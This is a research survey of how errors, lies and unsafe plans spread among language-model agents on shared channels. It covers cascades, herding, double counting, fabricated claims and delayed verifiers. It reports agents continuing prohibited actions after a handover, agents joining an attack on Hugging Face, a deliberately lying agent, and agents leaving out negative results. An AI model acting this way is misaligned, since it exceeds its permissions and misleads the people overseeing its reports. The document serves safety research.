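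Teams lost their advantage when agents had too few actions to explore properly. On two games, Park and colleagues gave each member of a five-agent team a fifth of the normal number of actions, and the team did worse than one agent with the whole allowance. Across all the games, separate agents were ahead until each had produced about 400,000 tokens, because teams first spent effort on coordination. More coordination does not always improve performance, either. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team design with 515% coordination overhead did not perform detectably better than one with 285%.

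The advantage also disappeared on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks whose official check runs only after the agents finish. Pairs of communicating agents completed 60.67% of tasks, while at least one of two separate agents succeeded on 62.36%. Agents could run some tests during a task, but these might cover only part of the requirements. In one task, the available test checked whether people could subscribe to a mailing list but not whether announcements reached them. Poor feedback may explain the result, but so may the fact that two separate agents produced two final results, either of which could pass, while each pair produced one. With only two team trials per task, the small difference could also be due to chance.

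The July agents' belief about the scorer had no verifier at all, because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer.

### What the reader already knows

Without a verifier, messages can still help if they carry evidence that the reader lacks. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi expresses this condition with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let Y be the correct answer, S the evidence that every agent has, X_1 to X_K the agents' private evidence and H everything they write to one another. Then:

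if I(Y; X_1, …, X_K | S) = 0, then I(Y; H | S) = 0

If private evidence adds nothing about the answer, discussion can't add anything either, because agents can only write from the evidence they have. A verifier can add something because it brings in outside information. Real models also miss some of the information in the text they are given, so a message may still help by prompting its reader to think again.

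In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, debate produced no measurable gain in accuracy. Five copies given the same exam questions scored 56.7% after debating, compared with an estimated 58.1% for voting over separate answers using the same amount of compute, a difference that could be due to chance. But debate made the group look more certain, even when it was wrong. The debaters ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers.

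Agents with different evidence can benefit from pooling it, but they may fail to do so. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options and split the decisive facts among the agents. Groups based on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups based on other Claude models did so only 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. To choose correctly, agents in a group had to recognise that their own facts mattered and persuade others who had seen evidence for the wrong option.

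In a search, the value of a shared result also depends on whether it says anything about the options other agents are considering. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, give the example of guessing a password. A failed guess tells the others nothing about the guesses they have yet to make. But if a faulty configuration consists of several settings, ruling out one setting eliminates every combination that contains it. For searches of this kind, they calculated how many other agents each agent must hear from before wrong hypotheses die out faster than new ones appear:

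d_c ≈ 2L ln(b) / (mT)

L is the number of possible settings, b is the number of new candidates each surviving candidate produces per round, m is the number of tests per agent per round, and T is the number of settings in the solution. For 40 agents searching the settings of an aircraft collision-avoidance program, the calculation without this approximation gives 10.9.

Simple rule-based agents closely matched the theory. Agents based on four language models came close to it, needing 10.1 to 12.9 neighbours, when software automatically shared every true test result with their neighbours. When told to help the team but left to choose what to report, they needed 12.9 to 29.2 neighbours, because they often left out results, especially negative ones. With more reasoning effort, agents based on GPT-6 Luna also chose the same tests as each other more often, so their messages contained less new information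 for the others. An open channel therefore does not guarantee that useful evidence reaches the agents that need it.

### What "not safe by default" can mean

Zhu's results support the claim that a shared channel is "not safe by default" in the narrow sense that opening one can cause harm even when every agent is cooperating and the channel improves the team's success rate. A developer who measured only success on allowed actions would have seen it rise from 55.9% to 96.5% and kept the channel open. The results do not show that most messages do harm. Most recommendations told the executor to check first, and those prevented violations. Keeping the channel closed is not a safe default either, since executors that needed information broke rules in 10.0% of cases when the channel was closed.

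Giving readers a way to check a claim is also not enough. Zhu's executors could check for an approval, but nearly all of those told to act directly did so. Park and colleagues instead told agents to look for a measured improvement before adopting an idea. Readers can sometimes check a claim by comparing sources, as in Anthropic's test with one lying scout. As that scout lied more often, agents based on Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

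A verifier can also confirm that a method works without checking whether agents should use it. Before hundreds of agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, a second agent had reproduced the method, which confirmed only that it worked. On a channel where agents share whatever scores well, a reliable verifier of success can speed up the spread of an unsafe method as much as a useful one.

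## How does one wrong message become the belief of a whole group?

In Zhu's experiment, each misleading recommendation had one reader, and the damage ended with that reader's action. On a shared channel, agents both read and post, so if one repeats an error, the next agent finds it in two posts instead of one. The error can then spread in at least four ways. Agents may count the same evidence more than once, defer to what looks like a majority, treat another agent's conclusion as an established fact, or save a claim and post it again later.

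### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose one agent has evidence that favours a wrong answer by 3 to 1, meaning that such evidence turns up three times as often when an answer is right as when it is wrong. A reader with no earlier reason to prefer either answer should then be 75% confident in the wrong one. Four other agents read the post and repeat its answer without checking anything. A reader who finds all five posts and takes them as independent multiplies the odds:

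3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

The evidence still supports only 75% confidence, not the 99.6% that corresponds to odds of 243 to 1. The four repeats add no information, because those agents would have copied the answer whether it was right or wrong.

The extra confidence does the most harm when a correction arrives. Suppose a sixth agent independently finds evidence that favours the correct answer by 9 to 1. A reader who counts the original evidence once will now favour the correct answer by 3 to 1, but one who counts it five times will still favour the wrong answer by 27 to 1, which is 96% confidence.

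Many real cases fall between a pure copy and a separate finding. If each of the four agents had made a quick check that favoured the answer by 1.2 to 1, the five posts together would justify odds of about 6 to 1, or 86% confidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) tests language models on evidence that partly shares a source, at four levels of dependence, and calculates the correct confidence for each level. It also cites work in which identical evidence helped weaker models and harmed stronger ones, so repetition does not always mislead.

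*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) also distinguishes between the number of reports and the number of "evidence roots", the original pieces of evidence behind them. In its simulation, the gap between the two numbers produced large errors in confidence. Because the simulation had the dependence between reports built in, it cannot show how language models treat repeated claims. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models and concludes that most are sensitive to at least some forms of shared source, so they may not multiply the odds as fully as the reader in the example. But the models also gave a message more or less weight depending on its stated source, even when nothing confirmed that source.

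Letting someone check the original material may not stop a group from accepting a rumour. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) measured how often agents with a shared feed accepted one. Acceptance stayed above 50% both when the group voted and when a judge with access to the original material decided.

### Following those who went first

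A group can settle on a wrong answer even if every member reasons correctly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how, using a model in which people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new product. Adopting is equally likely to be a good or a bad choice. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability *p*, and can see what everyone before them chose but not why.

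The first person follows their own signal, so the second can work out what that signal was. The second makes the same choice if their own signal agrees, and tosses a coin if it conflicts, because the evidence is then balanced. If the first two people both adopt, the third should adopt too, even with a signal against it, because the two earlier choices outweigh one signal. The fourth person knows that the third would have adopted anyway, so they learn nothing from the third choice. They face the same decision as the third person did, and so does everyone after them. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade, in which people do best to copy those ahead of them, whatever their own information suggests.

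Cascades start quickly. After an even number of people *n*, the chance that none has started is

P(no cascade) = (p − p²)^(n/2)

and the chance that the queue eventually ends up in the wrong cascade is

P(wrong cascade) = (1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

A signal with *p* = 0.75 is as strong as the 3 to 1 evidence in the earlier example. With such signals, the chance that ten people decide in turn without a cascade is about 0.02%, and the chance of a wrong cascade is 19%. A longer queue does not make a wrong cascade less likely. But if 101 people with such signals voted separately, the majority would almost never be wrong.

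Double counting makes people more confident than a cascade does. In a cascade, someone who understands how the queue works is no more confident after a thousand matching choices than after the first two, which justify about 81% confidence. Someone who double counts treats the thousand choices as separate judgments and becomes nearly certain.

The result depends on people seeing others' choices but not the signals behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if people can also see earlier signals, a long enough run of opposing signals will change what they do. In the duplicate-records example, a post that contains only the number 46 is like a choice in the queue, whereas one that lists the duplicates lets the next agent examine the evidence.

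Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on so little information that a small amount of new public information can reverse one. People who ignore the crowd and act on their own signal can also help break a wrong cascade, since they reveal that signal to everyone who decides after them. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017), which studies how to break wrong cascades, notes that many participants in laboratory experiments behave this way.

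### How readily language models follow a majority

Language models often give up their own answer when others disagree. In *Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025), a model answered multiple-choice questions, saw one other agent's answer, and then answered again. The model changed its answer 48% of the time when the other agent chose the option the model had considered second most likely, and 29% of the time when the other agent chose the one it had considered least likely. On factual questions, seeing the second most likely option also lowered accuracy. This is a particular concern for groups of identical agents, because an error that one copy makes will often look plausible to the others.

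The models resisted more when they were sure of their answers. The second-choice answer changed 9% of responses on one set of science questions, compared with 51% on a harder set. With several other agents, the best predictor of whether a model changed its answer was the number who disagreed minus the number who agreed. Models changed their answers most often when the others gave reasons.

Whether an agent passes on a post can depend on the number of accounts that have shared it, as well as the proportion. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked agents whether they would share a political post that some of the accounts they followed had already shared. Agents shared it at most 1% of the time when two of ten accounts had done so, but 20 to 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. The agents used a small model,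 Mistral 7B, and were told to maximise engagement, so the experiment measured their willingness to pass on a post, not their belief in it.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) let majorities form without planting any answer. Agents took turns choosing four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, reading the lyrics and recommending the ones they liked. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents did this without seeing other agents' recommendations. Another 16 groups of 720 saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, and in half of these groups the most recommended songs were listed first.

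Seeing the counts changed the results for every model. For all 13 models, when popular songs came first, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. Groups of agents generally moved further from independent choices than people had in the original experiment, but the comparison is rough because those people listened to real songs and chose which to download. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, herded less than the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human result. There is no correct song, so the experiment demonstrates herding but not error.

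### Ten agents that agreed more and were right less often

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested whether following others reduces accuracy. Ten copies of a small model answered a hard question and then revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and short explanations before revising. In the control condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer. The most common final answer became the team's answer.

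| Test and model | Team accuracy after debate | Team accuracy after revising alone | Agents adopting the most common answer | Right answers abandoned in debate | Wrong answers corrected in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 73.4% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| Maths, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 26.5% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 58.4% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
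| Exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 85.5% | 12.9% | 18.9% |
| Exam questions, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 80.5% | 14.8% | 17.7% |
| Exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 70.2% | 21.4% | 15.8% |

Teams did worse after debate in all six cases, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. The most common answer is often right, so adopting it is not a mistake in itself. In three of the six cases, agents corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they abandoned right ones.

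In the maths results for Qwen, debate made the average agent slightly more accurate than revising alone did, but it made the group's vote less accurate. The average agent was right 56.1% of the time after debate and 54.0% after revising alone. Taking a vote added only 2.7 points after debate, compared with 7 points when agents had worked separately. Voting helps when agents make different mistakes, because the wrong answers then split the vote. Debate made the agents more alike, so they shared more mistakes.

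Agreement also became a poor guide to accuracy. On the exam questions, 90.1% of Qwen agents agreed on an answer after debate and 81.7% after revising alone, yet the debating teams were right less often. In 74.3% of cases, at least one debating agent ended with the right answer, but the team chose it in only 60.7%.

Most of the conformity appeared with very little exposure. On the maths test, Qwen agents that saw only two others adopted the most common answer 69.4% of the time, almost as often as those that saw nine. When Bertalanič and Fortuna instead showed the agents explanations of unrelated problems, the team's accuracy rose to 63.2%, so explanations of the actual question had no measurable benefit.

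The most extreme result, in which Ministral abandoned 70% of its right answers, should be treated with caution because agents had only 350 tokens for each maths answer. In a trial on the exam questions, the same limit had cut off most of Ministral's answers. All three models are also much smaller than those developers now use for demanding work. A preliminary test with a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen found even more conformity (95.4%), but the study did not test reasoning models.

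### Accepting a conclusion without checking its premise

An agent may check whether a conclusion follows without checking the facts behind it. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital forensics example in which an examiner interpreted records of when files were last opened, based on the unsupported premise that Windows 10 stops recording those times by default. Language models had the information needed to object, but most confirmed the interpretation. If an agent then posts that confirmation on a shared channel, the premise looks as if someone has checked it.

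Becker and colleagues studied groups in which no agent intended to deceive the others. Three copies of a model debated questions about common sense, general knowledge or morality after one, two or all three had read a false passage about the question. As a control, three separate agents with the same passages voted without talking. Without this control, a group with one misinformed member can look robust only because the other two outvote it.

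Reading a relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant passages usually made little difference. A false claim written as propaganda or a rumour lowered accuracy about as much as a plain statement of the same claim.

When one agent in three was misinformed, debate was never significantly more accurate than the separate vote. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 points less accurate, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others. That agent disagreed more often than the others did, so it had more chances to change minds. But an uninformed agent that disagreed with the misinformed one was no more likely to adopt its answer than any other dissenter's. Others adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last in each round (24 to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

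Groups also showed some resistance to misinformation. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was up to 24 points more accurate than the separate vote, although one of the three models did not benefit on every task. Presumably an agent that rejected the false passage could persuade others. On the common-sense questions, giving one agent a true passage produced 48 to 81% of the gain from giving one to all three, while giving one agent a false passage produced only 25 to 28% of the corresponding loss. But when every agent had read the false passage, debate could not repair the damage, and the groups scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had read nothing.

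A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised the accuracy of fully misinformed groups by up to 18 points when they voted, and it did not measurably lower accuracy when the information was true. An additional agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never improved accuracy; the other agents had already stated their answers by then.

One of the three models wrote the false passages, and the debates used only those that the other two judged to support the wrong answer. On the moral and common-sense questions, the excluded passages were three to seven times less harmful to single agents, so a typical false passage would probably do less damage than the ones used in the debates.

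### One false witness among five

In the debates that Becker and colleagues ran, every agent could attempt the question alone. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested groups that had to combine what their members knew. Five agents had to work out together where an object in a story ended up after people moved it several times, and each agent had seen only some of the moves. In one story, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle and finally back to the pantry. Two agents, Hannah and Lucas, saw the last move.

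The researchers ran 120 stories with each of three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.5), once with honest agents and once with Hannah's counterpart lying, for a total of 360 runs per condition. A lie might be an invented further move, such as someone returning the turnip to the bottle. A run counted as a success when at least three of the four other agents chose the correct place.

Groups succeeded in 72.5% of runs when all agents were honest and in 14.2% when one agent lied. In about half of the failures with a liar, a majority chose the false location, and in the other half the group reached no answer. The loss of the liar's evidence cannot explain the drop, because in a separate test with GPT-5.5, groups that received no report from that agent still succeeded in 93 of 120 runs.

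Most of the damage came before any discussion. Agents voted privately five times: before reading anything from the others, after reading everyone's first reports, and after each of three rounds of discussion. On the first vote, most agents said they did not know, and no group had a correct majority. By the second vote, the gap between honest groups and groups with a liar had reached about 85% of its final size. Discussion then raised the honest groups' success rate by another 10.8 points. In groups with a liar, it mainly turned uncertainty into agreement on the wrong place, and majorities for that place became 15.8 points more common.

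Lucas's counterpart, the honest witness, reported the correct location in every run, and the remaining three agents mentioned that report about as often as the lie. But they endorsed the false location in 70.7% of their statements and the correct one in 25.4%. By the last round, more than half of them had cited evidence from both witnesses, and fewer than 45% of that group voted for the correct location.

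Every lie presented the wrong location as the more recent one, so these figures do not establish that agents prefer falsehoods. Lucas's report that the turnip reached the pantry does not rule out a later move, and an agent with no reason to suspect Hannah could reasonably accept both reports and choose the bottle. The experiment shows how much harm a false report can do when honest evidence does not directly contradict it, but it provides less evidence about lies that openly conflict with what other agents saw.

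Agents with no first-hand evidence were more cautious. Yan and colleagues asked three such agents to read the finished discussions and vote. They reached a majority for the false place in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants, but reached one for the correct place about as often (32 runs, compared with 31). When these agents joined the discussion, majorities for the false place fell by 90%. Majorities for the correct place also became rarer, so the group avoided the wrong answer mostly by remaining undecided.

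### Saving a claim and posting it again

The researchers also traced how far each witness's report travelled, counting a direct reference to it as one step, a reference to that reference as two, and so on. By the last round, among agents that had cited evidence from only one of the two witnesses, chains of references averaged 2.66 steps for the false report and 1.33 for the true one. Much of the apparent support for the lie therefore came from agents quoting one another, and the lie kept circulating after its author had left.

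Saving claims makes such chains harder to recognise. Suppose agent D reads A's count of 46 duplicates and saves a summary stating that the file contains 46 duplicates, without noting that the number came from A or that D did not check it. Later, after the software has trimmed A's context, A could read the summary and take it as confirmation of its own count, even though no agent was dishonest.

A summary can also make a guess look like a fact. An agent may suggest that one true observation explains another. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* warns that this suggestion can end up being presented as a verified conclusion as agents summarise and repeat it. Checking each observation would not reveal the error if they are all true. The study recommends recording which pieces of evidence support a conclusion and which connections between them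 an agent added. This record, known as provenance, would also help agents find the conclusions that need correcting when someone disproves a premise. It only works if agents use it, and *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* cites two studies in which recognising a claim's source did not ensure that models took it into account.

### When honest agents share too much with like-minded ones

Recording sources would prevent double counting, but a group can go wrong even without double counting. Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds*, simulated 100 agents that never lied and never counted the same evidence twice. Each agent was a simple program, not a language model. It held a numerical belief about which of two statements was true and updated it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

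Each agent began with one piece of evidence of known reliability. The average reliability was only 59%, so a sizeable minority started out favouring the false statement. Agents then repeatedly chose partners and received evidence from them. If B_i is agent *i*'s confidence in the true statement, the probability that it chose agent *j* was

P(i chooses j) = (1 − |B_i − B_j|)^h / Σ_m (1 − |B_i − B_m|)^h

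where the sum covers all other agents. The number *h* sets how strongly agents prefer like-minded partners. At *h* = 0, they choose at random. At *h* = 10, an agent with 70% confidence is about 165 times less likely to choose a partner with 30% confidence than one who shares its view exactly.

A second number, *k*, limited how many pieces of evidence a partner could pass on at once. Partners sent their most reliable evidence for each side, dividing it in proportion to their own belief. With *k* = 10, a partner that was 80% confident would send up to eight pieces in favour and two against.

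A high limit worked best when agents met at random, and almost everyone reached the truth. But when agents strongly preferred like-minded partners, a high limit split the population into two confident groups, one of them wrong. The University of Groningen's *How a free flow of information can amplify incorrect ideas* (2026) explains this using rain as an example. Agents who think it is raining mostly talk to others who agree, and the evidence they exchange makes them all more certain.

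The harm therefore came from combining heavy sharing with like-minded partners. Across all settings, a higher limit improved the average accuracy of beliefs. Even the worst combination usually left the population better informed than no sharing, though it gained much less than it could have. The agents also reasoned imperfectly, because they took each piece of evidence at face value and did not account for their partner having chosen what to send based on its own belief.

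A board where every agent reads every post is closer to the random setting, because agents do not choose partners. The like-minded setting is closer to a system in which agents subscribe to topics or search a shared memory for entries that match what they already think. An agent in such a system could trace every claim to a separate, honest source and still see mostly evidence that supports its own error.

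## Does misleading content spread faster than its correction?

A false belief does less harm if a correction soon replaces it. Many people expect corrections to spread more slowly because they think falsehoods travel faster than the truth. The best-known evidence for this is *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which found that false stories on Twitter spread faster and reached more people than true ones. But the study compared false stories with true stories, not with their own corrections. It also studied people, and language-model agents may not share their reasons for passing on news.

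Among agents, the claim that misleading content spreads faster than its correction can mean four things. The false message may start earlier, reach more agents, be accepted more readily, or last longer.

### A head start at equal speed

Suppose agents pass messages privately, and each agent that holds a message passes it to one new agent per round, so the number of holders doubles. One agent starts a false claim in round 0, and another starts a correction in round 5. From then on, the numbers of holders in round *t* are

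false claim = 2^t

correction = 2^(t − 5)

Agents holding the false claim outnumber those holding the correction by 2^5, or 32, to 1. In round 9, for example, 512 agents hold the false claim and 16 hold the correction. In a group of 1,000, every agent holds one or the other a round later, with about 970 holding the false claim and 30 holding the correction. The ratio then stays the same if no agent switches.

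The false claim and the correction spread at the same speed, so the gap between them comes entirely from the correction's delay, and each further round of delay doubles it. A faster correction could catch up in a large enough group. If the number of agents holding it tripled each round, it would overtake the false claim in round 14, when more than 16,000 agents would hold the false claim. A group of 1,000 is too small for this, so the correction could overtake the false claim there only by changing the minds of agents that already hold it.

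### Adding recovery

The epidemic model that Wu and colleagues propose for unsafe behaviour allows agents to change sides. At any time, an agent is susceptible, exposed (it has read an unsafe plan but not adopted it), infected (it acts on the plan or passes it on) or recovered. An infected agent recovers if it corrects itself or if someone isolates or resets it, and it can later become infected again. Three quantities determine whether an outbreak grows: the rate λ at which an infected agent passes the plan to others, the probability *q* that a recipient adopts it, and the rate γ at which infected agents recover. Together they give the average number of new infections that each infected agent causes:

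R₀ = λq / γ

Suppose an infected agent reaches four others before it recovers. If 20% of them adopt the plan, R₀ is 0.8, and the outbreak dies out after infecting 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents on average, including the first. If 30% adopt it, R₀ is 1.2, and the outbreak can grow until few susceptible agents remain. A correction therefore has to lower *q* or raise γ enough to bring R₀ below 1, but it doesn't have to reach agents before the false claim does.

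The model treats the start of an outbreak separately. If each decision has a probability *p* of producing a first unsafe plan, the chance of at least one in *M* independent decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^M. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the chance after 10,000 decisions is 63%. Training agents to produce such plans less often makes outbreaks rarer but not smaller.

Wu and colleagues measured something close to *q* for a single handover. In each of 20 scenarios, an agent took over a task from a predecessor that had been about to take a prohibited action, and its only instruction was "Continue". A model with weakened safeguards had written the predecessor's part. The four models in the main comparison took the prohibited action in 40 to 95% of scenarios after a handover, compared with 10 to 90% when the researchers requested it directly and 0 to 5% in ordinary tasks. Each model's rate was 5 to 45 percentage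 points higher after a handover than after a direct request.

How complete the plan was also mattered. One model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, took the prohibited action in 85% of scenarios when the history included the predecessor's final, unfinished action, but never when the researchers cut the history short. In all of those shortened runs, the model either timed out or left the task unresolved, so they don't show that it recovered. The experiment did not measure λ, γ or whether agents passed the plan on, so it cannot show whether R₀ exceeds 1 in any real system.

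### Why a board is different

On a message board, one post can reach every reader at once. A correction posted five rounds late is visible to as many agents as the original, so the 32 to 1 ratio no longer applies. The effect of the delay depends on what readers did before the correction appeared.

The damage from a false post depends on how quickly agents work as well as on how quickly messages spread. Suppose 100 agents read a false post in round 0, and eight of them act on it and finish their tasks in each round. By the time a correction appears in round 5, 40 agents have acted and left, and the other 60 can still use the correction. If 20 agents finished in each round, none would be left to read it. If no agents acted before round 10, the delay might do no harm.

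A misleading claim does more damage when agents copy it. An agent that saved the claim in its notes may drop it after reading the correction, then find it there again later. If the agent copied the claim to another channel, readers there may never see the correction. Even on the same board, some agents may never open a later post, just as some never opened the final summaries in the function-prediction experiment.

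A correction also has to be posted before it can spread, and agents do not always report that an idea has failed. In search experiments by Zheng and colleagues, agents could choose which test results to share with their neighbours. When told to help the team, agents based on Qwen3.5-9B reported 50% of their positive findings but only 36% of their negative ones. GPT-6 Luna agents reported about 84% of each. Agents rarely misreported a result (at most about 1% of reports), so the main problem was that they left results out. Where agents post successes more often than failures, a wrong idea can persist because the evidence against it is not posted, even if both would spread equally well once posted.

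### When truth and falsehood start together

Testing whether agents accept falsehoods more readily than truths requires giving the falsehood no head start. In Yan and colleagues' stories about moved objects, an honest witness and a lying one reported at the same time. Agents that had cited only the true report later took up the false one in about 83% of cases, while agents that had cited only the false report later took up the true one in about 38%. But the lying witness always presented the wrong location as the more recent one. A correction would normally have that advantage, since it comes later and can name the error it corrects.

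By contrast, Becker and colleagues found that on common-sense questions, a single true passage produced a larger share of the possible gain than a single false one did of the possible loss. The difference was smaller on general-knowledge questions (27 to 50% of the possible gain, compared with 8 to 35% of the possible loss), and one of the three models showed none. However, agents that had read a false passage corrected themselves in only 10 to 36% of cases.

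How far a message spreads also depends on who sends it. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026, "the network study") is about groups of agents that form their own connections.

In the experiment with Gemini 3.5 Flash agents, false claims that started with well-connected agents spread faster and further, while those that started at the edge of the network often stayed there. True evidence also spread further from well-connected agents. A correction from an agent that few others read may therefore spread more slowly than an error from one that many read, regardless of what agents think of the content. None of these results suggests that agents generally prefer falsehoods.

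### A wristband that never existed

In 2026, paid services filled the web with articles promoting a smart wristband that did not exist, and several AI assistants then recommended it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) modeled an experiment on this case in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, and compared the outcome to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory.

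The researchers wrote 540 false claims about invented things, such as a new member of a real pop group, and checked that no real record matched them. For each claim, they instructed one agent, the fabricator, to defend it. Five other agents, which they call honest, had no instructions to favour either side. All six could search a small simulated web that at first held only real pages on related topics.

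In round 0, the fabricator published an article and sent messages supporting the claim. In each of the next ten rounds, every agent searched the web for the claim, saw the top three results, and read its neighbours' latest messages and its own private notes. It then accepted the claim, rejected it or declared itself uncertain. It also sent a message and rewrote its notes. Honest agents that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it.

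The table compares how often agents accepted a claim when asked about it alone with how often they accepted it after ten rounds. The second figure is an average over three arrangements: every agent connected to every other, a tree, and two communities.

| Model | Accepted when asked alone | Accepted after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
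| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |

The highest figure was 96.0%, for Qwen3-32B with all agents connected to each other. For most models, how the agents were connected made little difference to the final result. Agents accepted plausible claims most often, but Qwen agents accepted even impossible ones, such as claims that contradict a mathematical definition, 82.4% of the time.

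In one run with GPT-5.5, the fabricator claimed that Xiaomi had released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan. In round 1, an honest agent found the fabricator's article and two pages about real Xiaomi wristbands. It answered that it was uncertain because only one source mentioned the Rowan. In round 2, all three of its search results were articles by agents in the experiment, and a neighbour reported accepting the claim because of the fabricator's article. The agent counted this one source several times, accepted the claim and published an article of its own.

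However, most of the acceptance came through search, which brought the fabricator's articles to every agent, and did not depend on agents persuading one another. When Yu and colleagues switched the channels on and off for Qwen3-8B, agents accepted 85.0% of claims with search alone, 27.5% with messages alone and 6.6% with private notes alone. Acceptance was still 83.1% when honest agents never published anything.

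### What happened after the fabricator stopped

To test persistence, the researchers stopped the fabricator before round 5 but left its articles and the agents' notes in place. Between rounds 5 and 10, acceptance changed by at most 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility, for both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. When the fabricator stayed active, final acceptance was at most 2.6 points higher. Because the articles and notes both remained, the test cannot show which sustained the belief.

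Yu and colleagues then compared two early measures, which began before the claim spread, with two late ones, which came after round 5. The fabricator stopped before round 5 in every case, and all the agents used Qwen3-8B.

| Measure | Start | Honest agents accepting | Claims that all five accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to judge independently | From the beginning | 79.7% | 76.3% |
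| "Official source" label on the original web pages | From the beginning | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| One article refuting the claim | After round 5 | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Notice to every agent that the claim is false | After round 5 | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The late corrections worked much better than the early precautions, but this does not show that waiting is better, because the corrections named the false claim and the precautions were general. The labels in particular had little chance of working, since none of the official pages mentioned the invented thing. Yu and colleagues did not test a notice that named the claim before it spread, which would have separated the effects of timing and content.

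The two corrections also differed in how they reached agents. Agents had to find the refuting article through search, where as many as 30 supporting articles (five by the fabricator and up to 25 by honest agents) competed with it for three places in the results. The notice went straight to every agent. It also came from the platform, with an instruction not to treat the claim as fact, so its authority and wording may account for some of the difference in their effects. Even with the notice, agents accepted more than a quarter of the claims.

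Stronger models may be easier to protect. When the fabricator used Qwen3-8B, honest agents using Claude Opus 5 accepted only 10.0% of a sample of 100 claims, while those using GPT-5.5 accepted 30.6%. The corrections might also work better on such models, but the researchers did not test this. They also did not put any true claims through the same process, so the experiment shows that false beliefs can spread widely and last when nothing contradicts them, but not that they spread better than true ones.

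### Corrections that are always late

The notice in that experiment arrived once. A verifier that checks claims continuously can be late every time, because it needs several rounds to look up evidence and by then the agents have moved on. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, models what happens next. Each agent's belief is a number, and its error *e* is the distance from the truth, which can be positive or negative. The errors of all agents change each round according to

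e(t+1) = (I − ηL) e(t) − ηκ e(t−δ) + ηg

The first term moves each agent towards its neighbours. *L* is a matrix that records which agents are connected, η sets the size of each step, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves the errors unchanged. Some agents, called correctors, always hold the true value, so their neighbours move towards the truth. The second term is the verifier, which pushes every agent towards the truth with strength κ, in proportion to the error the agent had δ rounds earlier. In the last term, *g* is a constant pull from faulty agents.

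A single agent with no neighbours and no faulty influence is enough to show the problem. Writing β for ηκ, its error follows

x(t+1) = x(t) − β x(t−δ)

The table gives the error when it starts at 1 and the verifier is two rounds late.

| Strength β | Round 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.13 | 0.25 |
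| 0.8 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −1.40 | −1.56 | −1.08 | 0.04 | 1.29 | 2.15 |

With the weaker correction, the agent reaches the truth in round 2. But the verifier is still responding to the error in round 0, so it pushes the agent past the truth. The swings then shrink, and the belief eventually settles. With the stronger correction, each swing is larger than the last. The boundary between the two is

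β_c = 2 sin(π / (4δ + 2))

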